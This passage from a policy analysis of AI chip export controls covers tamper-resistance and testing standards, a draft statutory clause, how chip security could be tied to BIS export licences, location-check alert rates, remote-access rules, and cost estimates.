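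The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. Jones Day (2026) explains that the 24-hour and 72-hour periods begin once an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain of the exploitation or incident, and that manufacturers need not report exploitation they already knew about before 11 September 2026.

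Two details are worth copying. Filing a report does not by itself increase the manufacturer's liability, so lawyers have less reason to advise against reporting. The national security team that receives a report can also delay passing it on for good security reasons. An American agency would need the same freedom, because smugglers could learn from a published flaw which firmware to keep.

#### The owner as attacker

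The European reporting rules are written for cases where the system's owner is the victim. Brombach quotes their definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires abuse "without permission of the system's owner". A smuggler who extracts the key from a chip he bought is the owner, so Nvidia would probably not have to report it. Nvidia would have to report the theft of its own signing key, which would count as a severe incident because it could let someone run malicious code on customers' chips.

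An American standard that borrowed the European text would have the same gap. It needs to state that the attacker may own the chip.

### The Internet of Things law

The US Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 took a narrower approach. It required NIST to write minimum security guidelines for connected devices that federal agencies own or control, and from December 2022 it generally barred agencies from buying devices that would prevent the agencies from following those guidelines. The act does not regulate private sales. It covers devices that sense or act on the physical world, such as cameras and thermostats, and excludes conventional computers, so it does not apply to AI servers.

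NIST had 90 days to publish the guidelines. It released drafts within weeks but did not finalize its main guidance until November 2021, almost a year after the law passed. The guidance covered fairly simple devices and required no new chips.

Petrie and colleagues suggest similar purchasing rules for AI chips. Agencies could require tamper protection and attestation in chips for high-security work, and the government could add both to FedRAMP, its security approval scheme for cloud services. This would create early customers for chips with these protections without requiring them for everyone. It would do little about diversion, though, because resellers abroad, in Malaysia for example, do not need federal contracts.

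### The missing tamper standard

No existing standard for tamper protection suits AI chips, which Petrie and colleagues identify as a bottleneck for all these routes. The European categories help show the size of the gap because they use a common scale for resistance to attack. The scale, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and comes from Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products.

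| AVA_VAN level | Attacker the product should resist | European use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic, using easily found weaknesses | Class I processors, if they claim a level at all |
| 2 and 3 | Basic to somewhat better equipped | Class II tamper-resistant processors |
| 4 and 5 | Moderate to high skill and resources | Smartcards and secure elements, at level 4 or above |

According to an early outline from BSI, the British standards body, Class I chips would resist attacks through software and networks but "do not claim physical tamper-resistance". CENELEC's later draft includes a section on tamper resistance but aims no higher than level 1. The companion draft for Class II chips, listed on the page for CENELEC's *WG 02*, covers attackers of "low but non-negligeable" potential. A bank card currently has to pass a harder physical test than a $35,000 GPU. A smuggling network with thousands of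 chips and a hired laboratory is probably a level 4 threat.

Putting a whole AI chip through a smartcard evaluation would be impractical, but it may also be unnecessary. Under the Commission's regulation, a secure element can be part of a larger chip. A standard could require level 4 for the root of trust and a lower level for everything around it. Testers would still have to examine the connection between the two, since an attacker who can't read the key may be able to get the root of trust to sign something false.

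The enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose is closer to another European category, "hardware devices with security boxes", which covers payment terminals and the sealed modules that banks use to store keys. The makers of these devices know how to erase secrets when someone opens the box, but not how to do it around a processor that gives off as much heat as an AI chip. NIST would have to develop that part almost from scratch.

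Smartcard evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card. This method suits export control well because those are the two terms in the cost-per-chip formula, so NIST could adapt an established scoring system to estimate the cost of attacks at scale.

### How to test a chip

The durations below are rough figures from practice. They depend heavily on how complex the product is and how well its manufacturer has prepared.

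| Method | Who checks | Typical time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The manufacturer | Weeks | Nobody independent looks before the sale |
| Industry firmware review | An approved security company | Weeks to a few months | Does not test the silicon |
| Red-teaming | Hired attackers | One to six months | Results depend on the team and its budget |
| Common Criteria evaluation | An accredited laboratory and a certification body | Six months to two years | Covers only the claims the manufacturer makes |
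| FIPS 140-3 validation | An accredited laboratory, then a government review | One to two years | Slow, and limited to the cryptographic module |

Self-declaration may be enforceable, because under the Chip Security Act a false declaration could be an export violation with a penalty of twice the value of the shipment. But a penalty after the sale does not bring the chips back, and AMD's faulty microcode check shows that a manufacturer can honestly believe a broken protection works.

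The Open Compute Project already runs a firmware review scheme called S.A.F.E. An approved company examines the source code and publishes a short signed report that includes the hash of the firmware. This works with attestation because a verifier can compare the hash a chip reports with the hash the reviewers approved.

Red-teaming is the best way to find out whether a smuggler could extract a key, because the testers try to extract one themselves. A standard should fix the testers' budget, time and access to design documents in advance. Otherwise a manufacturer could hire a weak team, give it two weeks and advertise that nobody had broken the chip.

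FIPS 140-3 validation is the most established American route, but the hardest to fit to this industry. Nvidia aims to release new data-centre chips every year. Suppose testing starts nine months before a chip goes on sale and takes 18 months. The certificate would arrive nine months after launch, so a rule that barred exports until certification would keep the chip off foreign markets for nine of its 12 months as the newest model.

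Reusing test results would save time. NIST's rules already let a manufacturer validate a self-contained security block within a chip and use it in other chips with less retesting. If Nvidia kept the same root of trust for three generations, it could go through the long evaluation once. A shorter test of each new chip would confirm that the designers had connected the block and set the fuses correctly.

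Updates are also a problem because a certificate normally covers a particular version, and every security fix creates a new one. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed EU guidance from July 2026 partly because it reduces the risk that routine fixes will trigger disproportionate compliance work. A chip standard should let the manufacturer release the fix first and have the laboratory review it afterwards.

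None of the long evaluations can meet the Chip Security Act's one-year deadline. Commerce might not publish its final criteria until the last day, and laboratories cannot test against them before then. The first rule could rely on self-declaration and a firmware review, and set a later date for laboratory tests to become compulsory.

### Machine-checked proofs

A formal proof can show that a whole class of failure is impossible, whereas testing can only show that the attempted attacks did not work. Software can check the proof automatically, but until recently writing one took too much work for most firmware. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

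AI models are lowering the cost of these proofs because they can now write much of a proof. The checking software rejects any invalid proof, so a model's mistake wastes time but does not let a false result through. A proof might show, for example, that firmware cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Such a size limit would matter little for a location check that accepts only short messages of fixed length, because a proof could cover every message the chip would accept. The read-only start-up code is the other obvious candidate for a proof, since nobody can patch it after the sale. Requiring proofs for these two small pieces of code now looks practical, but requiring them for all of a GPU's firmware would be premature, especially as much of it is secret and was not written with proofs in mind.

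A proof covers only the property someone chose to state, so code with no memory errors may still accept the wrong signature. Human reviewers should therefore read the stated properties closely and let the software check the proof. Most proofs also assume that the processor executes each instruction correctly. A voltage glitch breaks that assumption, so laboratories would still have to attack the hardware.

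### A model clause

The following clause uses the Chip Security Act's definition of a covered product and adds domestic sales.

1. Nobody may sell or export a covered product for the first time unless Commerce has listed its model as meeting the minimum standard.
2. The standard must ensure that every covered chip, in every mode in which it can do a customer's work:
   - has a secret key that no other chip has and that nobody, including the owner, can read or copy;
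   - runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and never goes back to a version that the manufacturer has withdrawn for a serious flaw;
   - can prove to a remote verifier which chip it is and which firmware it is running;
   - makes the key unusable before anyone can debug the chip;
   - prevents one customer from reading or changing another's data.
3. For each property, Commerce must publish the minimum cost per chip of defeating it, on the assumption that the attacker owns the chip. NIST must write the tests.
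4. A laboratory that Commerce selects must test each model, using chips that it picks at random. The manufacturer may release a security fix before the laboratory reviews it.
5. The manufacturer must fix serious flaws for five years after the last sale. It must tell Commerce within 72 hours of learning that anyone, including an owner, has defeated a property in paragraph 2.
6. Properties that existing chips can meet through firmware apply one year after enactment, and until laboratories are ready Commerce may accept a declaration and a firmware review. Other properties apply to designs that go to the factory more than 18 months after Commerce publishes the standard, and to all new units five years after publication.
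7. Commerce may not use this clause to require a function that lets anyone disable a chip remotely.

The words "in every mode" stop a manufacturer from relying on protections that the owner can switch off, such as Nvidia's confidential computing. Selecting chips at random makes it harder to send the laboratory a specially prepared sample. Letting Commerce select the laboratory prevents manufacturers from choosing a lenient one.

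Other gaps remain. Paragraph 2 protects the chip but not the server's management controller or central processor, so a server maker could put a listed GPU beside a controller that accepts any firmware. Congress could fix this by applying the firmware rule to every processor in the server that can control the GPU. The standard also would not apply to a company that makes chips for its own American data centres, because it neither sells nor exports them. That is tolerable for export control, because moving those chips to Singapore would count as a first export, but it leaves the company's models less protected in the United States.

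A manufacturer might also avoid the rollback rule by never withdrawing a flawed version. Commerce could treat a version as withdrawn once CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists one of its flaws as exploited. Commerce should also review the cost figures in paragraph 3 every two years, since they could go out of date. If a chip then fails the standard, the clause should allow perhaps six months for a fix, because removing the chip from the list immediately could halt billions of dollars of lawful sales.

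Companies could rush designs to the factory before the deadline and keep selling them for several years. New chips come out every year, which limits the problem because few customers building a new data centre want a three-year-old chip. Smugglers are more willing to take older chips, but they could get those anyway.

The hardest gap to close is that an owner can keep running a flawed firmware version. Paragraph 2 does not require anyone to install new firmware, and forcing the update would come close to the kill switch that paragraph 7 rules out. Instead, whoever checks the chip's attestations will have to reject the outdated version, and the exporter's licence will have to give the owner a reason to avoid that rejection.

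## Linking the standard to export licences

An export licence can give owners a reason to update their firmware and answer location checks, because BIS decides whether they get more chips. Congress or BIS could connect the two in four ways:

- make compliance a condition of every export
- write it into individual licences
- exempt compliant chips from licensing, or approve them faster
- vary the requirements by destination

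BIS has tried versions of most of these, but has nearly always attached its conditions to the buyer or the building rather than the chip.

### Security conditions so far

Under the Validated End User programme, BIS vets a customer once, and exporters can then ship to that customer without a separate licence for each order. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres. Applicants had to meet high standards of physical security and cybersecurity, but those standards applied to the site, not to the design of its chips.

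BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came closer to a chip standard. It extended some form of restriction to all but 18 countries and created new routes around the licence requirement, including a national version of the data-centre authorisation. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Institute for Progress fellow Burga, a company seeking this authorisation had to be able to verify that its chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS listed timed location checks as one way to do this.

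BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until the interim final rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The interim rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several licence exceptions and a control on AI model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Before that, exporters had to work out which parts still applied. BIS (2026) advised that they still needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule.

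For China itself, BIS loosened its policy in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, defined as those with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must meet a long list of conditions:

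- American customers must not have to wait longer for their orders.
- The computing power shipped to China and Macau must not exceed half of what American customers have received in the same product.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must describe the site's physical security.
- BIS must receive a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

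The laboratory checks only that the chip is no faster than the exporter claimed. None of the conditions concerns the chip's security, so a shipment could pass even if the chips would run firmware from any source. Still, the arrangement would be a useful starting point for a security standard, because the laboratory has no financial stake in the sale, picks its own samples and tests them before the chips leave the country. It could check secure boot and rollback protection at the same time, although measuring how hard it is to extract a key would take much longer.

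Under the January policy, a location check alone cannot show whether an H200 in Shenzhen is legal or smuggled. A Chinese company that applies for H200s in Shenzhen gets case-by-case review, but it faces a presumption of denial if it applies for the same chips for its Malaysian data centre. Moving H200s from Malaysia to China also faces a presumption of denial. An investigator who found an H200 in Shenzhen would therefore need to know which licence it left under.

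According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), shipments to American-headquartered companies in Malaysia need no licence under the November rule if BIS receives monthly reports. The exemption depends on the buyer's nationality and paperwork, so an American cloud company could fill a data centre in Johor with badly protected chips without a licence, while a Malaysian company would need one for even the most secure chips.

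The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, would set limits that BIS could not relax. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If the Act were signed on 31 December 2026, the bar would last until at least the end of June 2028. The Act is also meant to require licences for remote access. An earlier House version would have exempted trusted American companies from some licences if they met security standards, but those standards again covered companies and their sites. The final text may differ on both points.

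No security feature would lift the bar on Blackwell sales. This is reasonable, because the chips are least able to resist a state that has physical access to them. Unfortunately, Commerce's first review of how well chip security mechanisms work is due at the end of 2028, so the bar could lapse six months before Congress sees the review.

### One shipment to Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 10,000 H200s, or 1,250 servers. At the average price Megaspeed reportedly paid per GPU, the order would cost about $350 million. No American company owns the buyer, so it needs a licence under the November rule however the government links the standard to exports.

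If every export had to meet the standard, Commerce would test the H200 once and add it to an approved list. The order would then comply without BIS considering the buyer, and so would an identical order from Microsoft in Ireland. The Chip Security Act takes this approach to location checks. Rehman points out that the Act's deadlines are maximums, so Commerce could act sooner.

A universal condition prevents smugglers from getting less secure chips through an exempt country or type of buyer. However, it has to be modest enough for every product to meet, and it is hard to enforce after a sale. If researchers found a serious flaw in the H200, BIS would have to either stop lawful exports worldwide or let a chip that no longer met the standard keep shipping.

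Conditions in an individual licence can be much more demanding because they apply to one buyer. BIS could release 2,000 chips first and hold back the other 8,000 until every chip in the first batch had responded from Malaysia for 90 days. The buyer could also have to install security updates within 30 days, admit inspectors at short notice, and get permission before moving or reselling any chip. The risk of losing $280 million of undelivered chips would deter the buyer from keeping flawed firmware by never updating it.

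That pressure drops sharply once the last chip arrives. An honest company will want more chips next year, but a shell company may not care about its next order. Individual conditions also take up officials' time, and two officials may set different terms for similar buyers. The conditions also don't apply to the American companies that the November rule exempts from licensing, unless BIS adds similar terms to the exemption.

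Under an exemption for compliant chips, the Malaysian company could buy a limited number without a licence. Burga proposed a yearly limit of 1,700 certified chips per company, compared with 200 uncertified ones. The order far exceeds both limits, so the company would have to spread it over six years or get a licence for most of it. Faster approval would suit an order this large better. BIS could promise a decision within 30 days if the chips were certified, but would still check who owned the buyer.

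Shell companies also weaken a rule based on quantity. Fifty of them could import 10,000 uncertified chips in a year at 200 each. If each company cost $3,000 to set up, that would add only $15 to the cost of a chip, though placing 50 orders without attracting attention would be harder. Six shell companies would be enough to import the same number of certified chips. That would be acceptable only if diversion of certified chips were much more likely to be detected.

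If requirements varied by destination, as the Chip Security Act allows, the Malaysian order would face closer monitoring than an Irish one. But smugglers could avoid that monitoring by changing their route. The 64 B300 servers in the Taiwanese indictments went through Japan, which is not among the five countries in the November rule. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to that list, but will usually do so after smugglers have changed their route.

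The best arrangement probably combines these approaches. Every chip should meet the same security requirements, but each monitoring visit costs money, so BIS should vary monitoring by destination and buyer and write the details into licences for large orders. BIS could then offer faster approval to manufacturers whose chips exceed the minimum.

### Burga's case for conditional controls

Burga starts from the drawbacks of broad bans. To keep chips out of China, BIS has to restrict sales to every country that smugglers might use, including many that are friendly to the United States. American companies lose customers, and foreign companies have a reason to design products without American parts. The ban also does nothing to limit how a chip is used once it has been smuggled.

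Burga proposes that export restrictions depend on how well a product resists smuggling and misuse. He also proposes that BIS describe protections that don't exist yet and offer easier exports to whoever builds them. A manufacturer that spends money on anti-smuggling features now gets nothing for it from BIS. Under Burga's scheme, it could sell more chips than a competitor that didn't add them.

His draft rule would create a "High Security" certificate for each chip model. To earn one, a manufacturer would have to offer either a way to verify regularly that the chip had not moved to a prohibited place, or a way to make it much less useful for prohibited work. BIS could certify chips on the first ground 60 days after publishing the rule and on the second after 10 months. In both cases, the protection would have to resist or reveal tampering and be costly to defeat, for example with a cost that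 rises with the number of chips. The cost per chip in the minimum standard reflects the same concern.

Manufacturers would have to prove that their chips qualified, perhaps by hiring people to attack them or offering rewards for finding flaws. BIS could get technical help from NIST and the Defense Department. One certificate would cover every identical chip. Burga contrasts this with an existing licence exception that requires approval for each shipment and has proved cumbersome.

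The second ground for certification would be contentious because one of Burga's examples is a chip that slows down when someone revokes its operating licence, which is close to the kill switch that Nvidia and many customers oppose. A standard that ruled out remote disabling could still use most of his scheme, but it would have to rely on location checks.

His main precedent is a 2016 rule in which BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. Cloud companies adopted the standard and now advertise it. The rule shows that BIS can relax a control for companies that meet a security standard, and that industry will respond. But the encryption already existed, and the recipient of an encrypted file does not necessarily have the key, whereas an exported chip contains its own key and the buyer has years to look for it.

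#### If someone breaks a certified chip

Under Burga's draft, an exporter would have to report successful tampering immediately, and BIS could revoke the certificate. Revoking it would stop new sales under the easier terms but would not bring back the chips already sold. If 100 companies had each imported 1,700 certified chips a year for two years, 340,000 chips would be abroad with a protection that no longer worked.

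Burga argues that the downside is small because his plan only tightens controls. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's text at the time, companies in many countries could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. He would have cut that limit to 200 in riskier countries but kept it at 1,700 for certified chips. If the certified chips turned out to be insecure, export controls would still have been no looser than before.

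That defence no longer works. Morrison Foerster lists only one surviving exception from the AI Diffusion Rule, for manufacturing, so the exception Burga wanted to amend has almost certainly gone. A Malaysian company now needs a licence, so letting it import 1,700 certified chips without one would loosen the present controls. If a chip's security were then broken, the United States would be worse off than if it had done nothing.

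BIS could limit the damage by capping the total number of chips exported under any one certificate and the number each company can buy. Buyers could also agree in advance to accept inspections if the certificate is revoked. Burga would not offer easier exports to China or Russia, whose governments have the skill and motive to defeat the protections.

#### If the reward never comes

A manufacturer needs two or three years to make major changes to a chip, but export policy can change much faster. A company that started building location checks in January 2025 to qualify for the national data-centre authorisation would have lost that incentive by May. BIS introduced the January 2026 policy without advance notice or public comment, as export law allows, and it took effect the day it was published. BIS could withdraw a promised relaxation just as quickly.

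Burga's approach makes this harder to solve. He would have BIS set broad goals and decide each application individually, because nobody can write an exact specification for a technology that doesn't exist. That is convenient for BIS, but a manufacturer could spend years on a design without knowing whether it would pass. A published test, such as a minimum cost per chip for extracting the key, would give designers a firmer target.

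Congress could make the promise more credible by putting it in a statute. For instance, a certified design could keep its faster approval for five years from its first sale unless someone broke its protection or the buyer violated the licence. Presidents and Commerce secretaries might resist because they would have less freedom to respond to events. Without some such commitment, manufacturers will probably add only features that are cheap or that customers already want.

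### From a failed check to a penalty

Suppose the Malaysian company has received all 10,000 chips, and one Monday 400 of them fail to answer. The June text of the Chip Security Act allows a reasonable time for repairs but gives no number of days. A licence could set out the steps like this:

| Day | What happens | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Landmarks repeat the challenge several times | Some chips answer, and the exporter closes those cases |
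| 1 to 14 | The owner checks the network, firmware and hardware, and reports repairs | Most honest failures end here |
| 15 | The exporter reports the remaining failures to BIS and pauses undelivered orders | BIS compares the serial numbers with its records |
| 16 to 30 | Inspectors visit at short notice and ask chips to sign a challenge | They find the chips, or they don't |
| After 30 | BIS closes the case or begins enforcement | New conditions, a blacklist entry, a fine or a prosecution |

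The repair period needs a firm deadline, or a smuggler could keep reporting broken switches while shipping the servers to Shenzhen. Fourteen days is long enough to ship them, so a new reseller might get five days, and an established cloud company with a good record might get 30.

If the inspectors find a failed network switch and 400 working chips, the case is closed. Empty racks would be strong evidence of diversion, but BIS would still have to show who moved the chips and when. The owner might claim a theft or an undocumented sale. Records of when each chip last responded would help, because 400 chips that stopped responding within an hour of each other probably did not wear out.

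The penalty depends partly on what counts as the transaction, which the exporter's lawyers and the government would presumably dispute. At $35,000 each, the 400 chips are worth $14 million, so a civil fine of twice their value would be $28 million. If BIS treated the whole order as the transaction, the limit could be $700 million.

Collecting the money is also a problem, because the buyer may be a Malaysian shell company with no assets left. BIS can put it on the Entity List, but its owners can register another company. The exporter is easier to reach, though it may have done everything the licence required. One answer would be to make risky buyers pay a deposit and return part of it for each year that their chips pass. A 10 per cent deposit on this order would be $35 million, and honest buyers would bear the cost of having that money tied up.

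### A million chips and 14,700 alerts

Even an accurate check can produce more false alerts than true ones, because most chips stay where they should. Suppose smugglers have diverted 0.5 per cent of a million exported chips, and the check flags 95 per cent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would produce 4,750 true alerts and 9,950 false ones.

| | Number of chips | Share flagged | Alerts |
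|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 5,000 | 95% | 4,750 |
| Not diverted | 995,000 | 1% | 9,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 14,700 |

The general formula is

share of alerts that are true = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of chips diverted, d is the share of diverted chips the check flags, and f is the share of honest chips it flags. Here the answer is about 32 per cent, so two alerts in three concern an honest owner. The check also misses 250 diverted chips.

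These rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If smugglers had diverted 5 per cent of the chips, there would be 47,500 true alerts and 9,500 false ones. If they had diverted 0.5 per cent and the false-alarm rate were cut to 0.1 per cent, there would be 995 false alerts. But a smuggler who had copied the keys could avoid almost every alert.

If the 1 per cent failure rate applied separately to each weekly check, about 40 per cent of honest chips would fail at least once a year. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce the false alerts from 9,950 to about 100 if each failure were independent, and would still catch about 90 per cent of the diverted chips. In practice, many failures are not independent, since a chip with a broken cable will fail the second check as well as the first. The repair period has to cover these repeated failures.

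BIS could not investigate the alerts one by one. In recent years it has had roughly 500 to 600 staff and a budget of around $200 million for all the products it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. It has typically made 1,000 to 1,500 overseas checks on buyers a year. At 1,500 a year, visiting 14,700 chips separately would take almost ten years.

Reading a file takes much less time. If an official spent half an hour on each alert, one round would take 7,350 hours, or about four people's work for a year. But if BIS opened a new case for every weekly failure, it would need more than 200 people, a large fraction of the agency. Exporters should therefore handle the first failures themselves and send BIS only those that remain unfixed after the repair period.

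Sorting alerts by site would help even more. A compliant data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 100 false alerts at these rates. In the Malaysian smuggling case that CNAS described, all 2,400 chips were diverted, so about 2,280 would have triggered an alert. Two schemes of that size would account for nearly all the diverted chips in the example. Inspectors could start with the few sites where most chips had stopped responding and check isolated failures at large data centres later.

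Burga calls BIS "chronically underfunded and understaffed" and gives this as a reason to make manufacturers prove that their chips are secure. Manufacturers can pay for tests, but BIS staff still have to judge the results and decide which buyers to trust. Recent rules have added to that work. BIS expected the January policy alone to bring about 100 more licence applications a year. It estimated that a standard application would take about 30 minutes, which looks optimistic given that each one needs supply figures, lists of remote users and a laboratory's certificate.

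In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the text of the November rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to answer exporters' questions about the rule and process the additional licence applications. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act without more money for BIS, Commerce will have a good reason to choose the mechanism that produces the fewest alerts, even if it catches fewer smugglers.

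### Rented chips

Improving a chip's keys or tamper protection would not stop a prohibited Chinese company from renting it over the internet, because renting does not require attacking the chip.

The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. For years, a company that could not buy a chip could often rent one abroad legally.

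The November rule narrows the gap by controlling the supply of chips to the data centre. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. The Malaysian company could rent 700 of its 10,000 H200s to Chinese customers without reaching it.

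Morrison Foerster describes several features meant to prevent evasion. Data centres that share resources and operate as a unit count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting its chips between two connected buildings. The rule also covers later changes of use. If the Malaysian company has only local customers when the chips arrive and later rents 1,000 to a Chinese company, it will then need a licence. Existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

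A Chinese laboratory could still get the use of 7,000 H200s by renting 700 from each of ten unconnected companies. This would work poorly for training a single large model, which needs fast links between chips, but well for running finished models or many smaller experiments. The laboratory could also rent through a shell company in another country that hides its owner. Suppliers violate the rule only if they have knowledge of the prohibited use, so a convincing shell company would protect both the supplier and the laboratory.

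Cloud companies can look for this through ownership checks, payment records and unusual patterns of use. The chip can help only a little. Attestation can confirm how many chips are in a data centre, so an auditor can compare that total with the operator's customer records. But the memory protection in the minimum standard can hide a suspicious customer's work from the operator, so enforcement has to rely on knowing who the customer is.

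Finished models are even harder to control, because someone who trains a model on rented chips can download its weights and run them elsewhere. BIS has removed the control that the AI Diffusion Rule placed on some model weights. But the January policy for H200s in China requires cloud operators to promise that they won't pass weights trained on those chips to undisclosed users without permission. A chip standard would not show whether they had kept that promise.

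A standard tied to export licences also does not cover chips that never pass through an American exporter, such as those Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC. BIS addresses this route with rules on what foundries must know about their customers, and the November rule tightens those requirements.

### When foreign law forbids the data transfer

A chip owner abroad may be unable to comply with both an American licence and local law. A timed reply carries little information, and a signed random number from a company's server is not normally personal data. The supporting records are more sensitive because a register can name the people responsible for each site, and the January policy's list of remote users reveals a cloud company's customers.

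Many privacy laws allow companies to transfer personal data abroad only with safeguards. The European Union's Data Act requires cloud companies to protect non-personal data held in Europe from foreign government access that would conflict with European law. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese buyer of licensed H200s might therefore break Chinese law by answering an American agency's questions about them.

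The buyer's consent does not resolve this conflict, because a company can't waive a duty its government imposed. BIS should ask about such conflicts before granting a licence, when it can still change the conditions or refuse the export. Once 10,000 chips are in a data centre, BIS's main threat is to refuse a licence for the buyer's next order.

In many countries, keeping the data local would be enough. A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur could time the replies, and a local auditor could hold the addresses and customer names. The exporter would receive only a code number and a pass or fail for each chip. If a chip failed, the two governments could exchange the details under an existing agreement. This exchange would be slower than direct access, so the agreement should set a deadline that fits within the repair and inspection periods.

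Inspections are similarly difficult because American officials generally need the host government's cooperation to enter a foreign data centre. Malaysia might prefer to send its own inspectors or accept an independent laboratory. BIS has some influence over governments that refuse to help, because under the November rule it can threaten countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. It would be hard to defend using that threat against a country for enforcing its privacy law. If local law blocks both remote checks and visits, BIS would do better to refuse a large shipment than to grant a licence whose conditions it cannot verify.

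## What the standard would cost and whether buyers would leave

Under a minimum standard, American chipmakers would have to pay to build and test the security features, and they might lose customers who objected to them. According to CSIS, chip companies worry more about the strategic risk of looking like an arm of US regulation than about the technical cost, and the available figures suggest they are right to.

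### What location checks would cost

CSIS estimates that the firmware update for timed location checks would cost under $1 million, and that a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It cites no source for either figure. The firmware estimate probably comes from IAPS, which expected a software-only scheme to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. If so, CSIS applied a figure for the whole scheme to the firmware alone, then added the cost of the servers.

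It is unclear where CSIS's landmark figure comes from. Both ends of the range come to $25,000 per server a year, so it looks like a flat price multiplied by a low and a high guess at the number of servers. IAPS's scheme needs only several dozen servers. Fifty at CSIS's price would cost $1.25 million a year, which is more than IAPS's total for several years, so IAPS must have assumed cheaper servers. Fifty small rented servers at $300 a month each would cost $180,000 a year. CSIS's price is probably more realistic for export control, because a landmark needs guarded premises, protected keys and someone to fix it when it fails.

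The difference hardly matters to Nvidia, whose revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, or about $880,000 a minute. At that rate, less than 15 minutes of revenue would pay for a year of landmarks at the highest estimate. Even if the true cost were ten times that estimate, it would be under 0.03 per cent of Nvidia's yearly revenue.

Building its own server network would be a noticeable expense for a small chip designer. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest, but sharing one network would also spread the cost. CSET calls the overall cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than IAPS's "relatively cheap".

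Inspections look like worse value than timed checks. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, told Tavenner that his team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks did. But running more scenarios doesn't correct an assumption that they all share. If smugglers learned to copy keys cheaply, timed checks would find very few diverted chips, however much was spent on them.

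### What new hardware and testing would add

Figures for the rest of the standard are much harder to find. CSIS reports that designing an entire leading-edge AI GPU costs more than $500 million on a 5-nanometre process and is projected to cost more than $700 million at 3 nanometres and below. Caliptra's design is free to use and needs very little circuitry, so most of the added cost would be engineers' time.

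If that time came to between 1 and 5 per cent of a $700 million design budget, it would cost $7 million to $35 million, or $7 to $35 per chip across a million chips. The percentages are guesses, but even the higher one would add only 0.1 per cent to the price of a $35,000 chip. Nvidia's cost would probably be near the bottom of the range because its recent chips already have a root of trust.

The estimate assumes the manufacturer adds the features before tapeout. Changing a finished design means making new masks, the patterned plates that print circuits onto silicon. A set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars, and the change delays the product by months.

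Laboratories typically charge from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand dollars to evaluate products such as smartcards and cryptographic modules under FIPS 140-3 or Common Criteria. Testing a large AI chip against a realistic physical attack would cost more, and there is no going rate because no suitable test standard exists.

Waiting for a certificate could cost a manufacturer far more than the fee. Suppose a late certificate held up exports of a new chip for nine months, delaying sales of $5 billion a month, or $45 billion in total. If a tenth of those sales never came back, the manufacturer would lose $4.5 billion. Letting manufacturers start with a declaration and a firmware review would therefore save them much more than a subsidy for laboratory fees.

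The standard could also raise costs by slowing chips down. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes trade-offs between precision, power, performance and cost, and concludes that no single method works best everywhere. A signed reply once a week takes almost none of a chip's time, but memory encryption and isolation run constantly. If they slowed every chip by 2 per cent, a company would need about 200 extra chips to do the work of 10,000. Those chips would cost that one buyer $7 million, more than half the highest estimate for the whole landmark network. A drafter should require measurements from real workloads before making these protections mandatory in every mode.

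| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware for timed checks | Under $1 million | CSIS; probably from IAPS |
| Landmark servers | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | CSIS; source unclear |
| Security circuits in a new design | $7 million to $35 million per design | Illustration: 1 to 5 per cent of $700 million |
| Laboratory tests | Up to several hundred thousand dollars for a small module | Typical fees; no figure for a whole AI chip |
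| Tamper-detecting enclosure | Unknown | No suitable product exists |
| Slower chips | $7 million per 10,000 chips | Illustration: 2 per cent slowdown |
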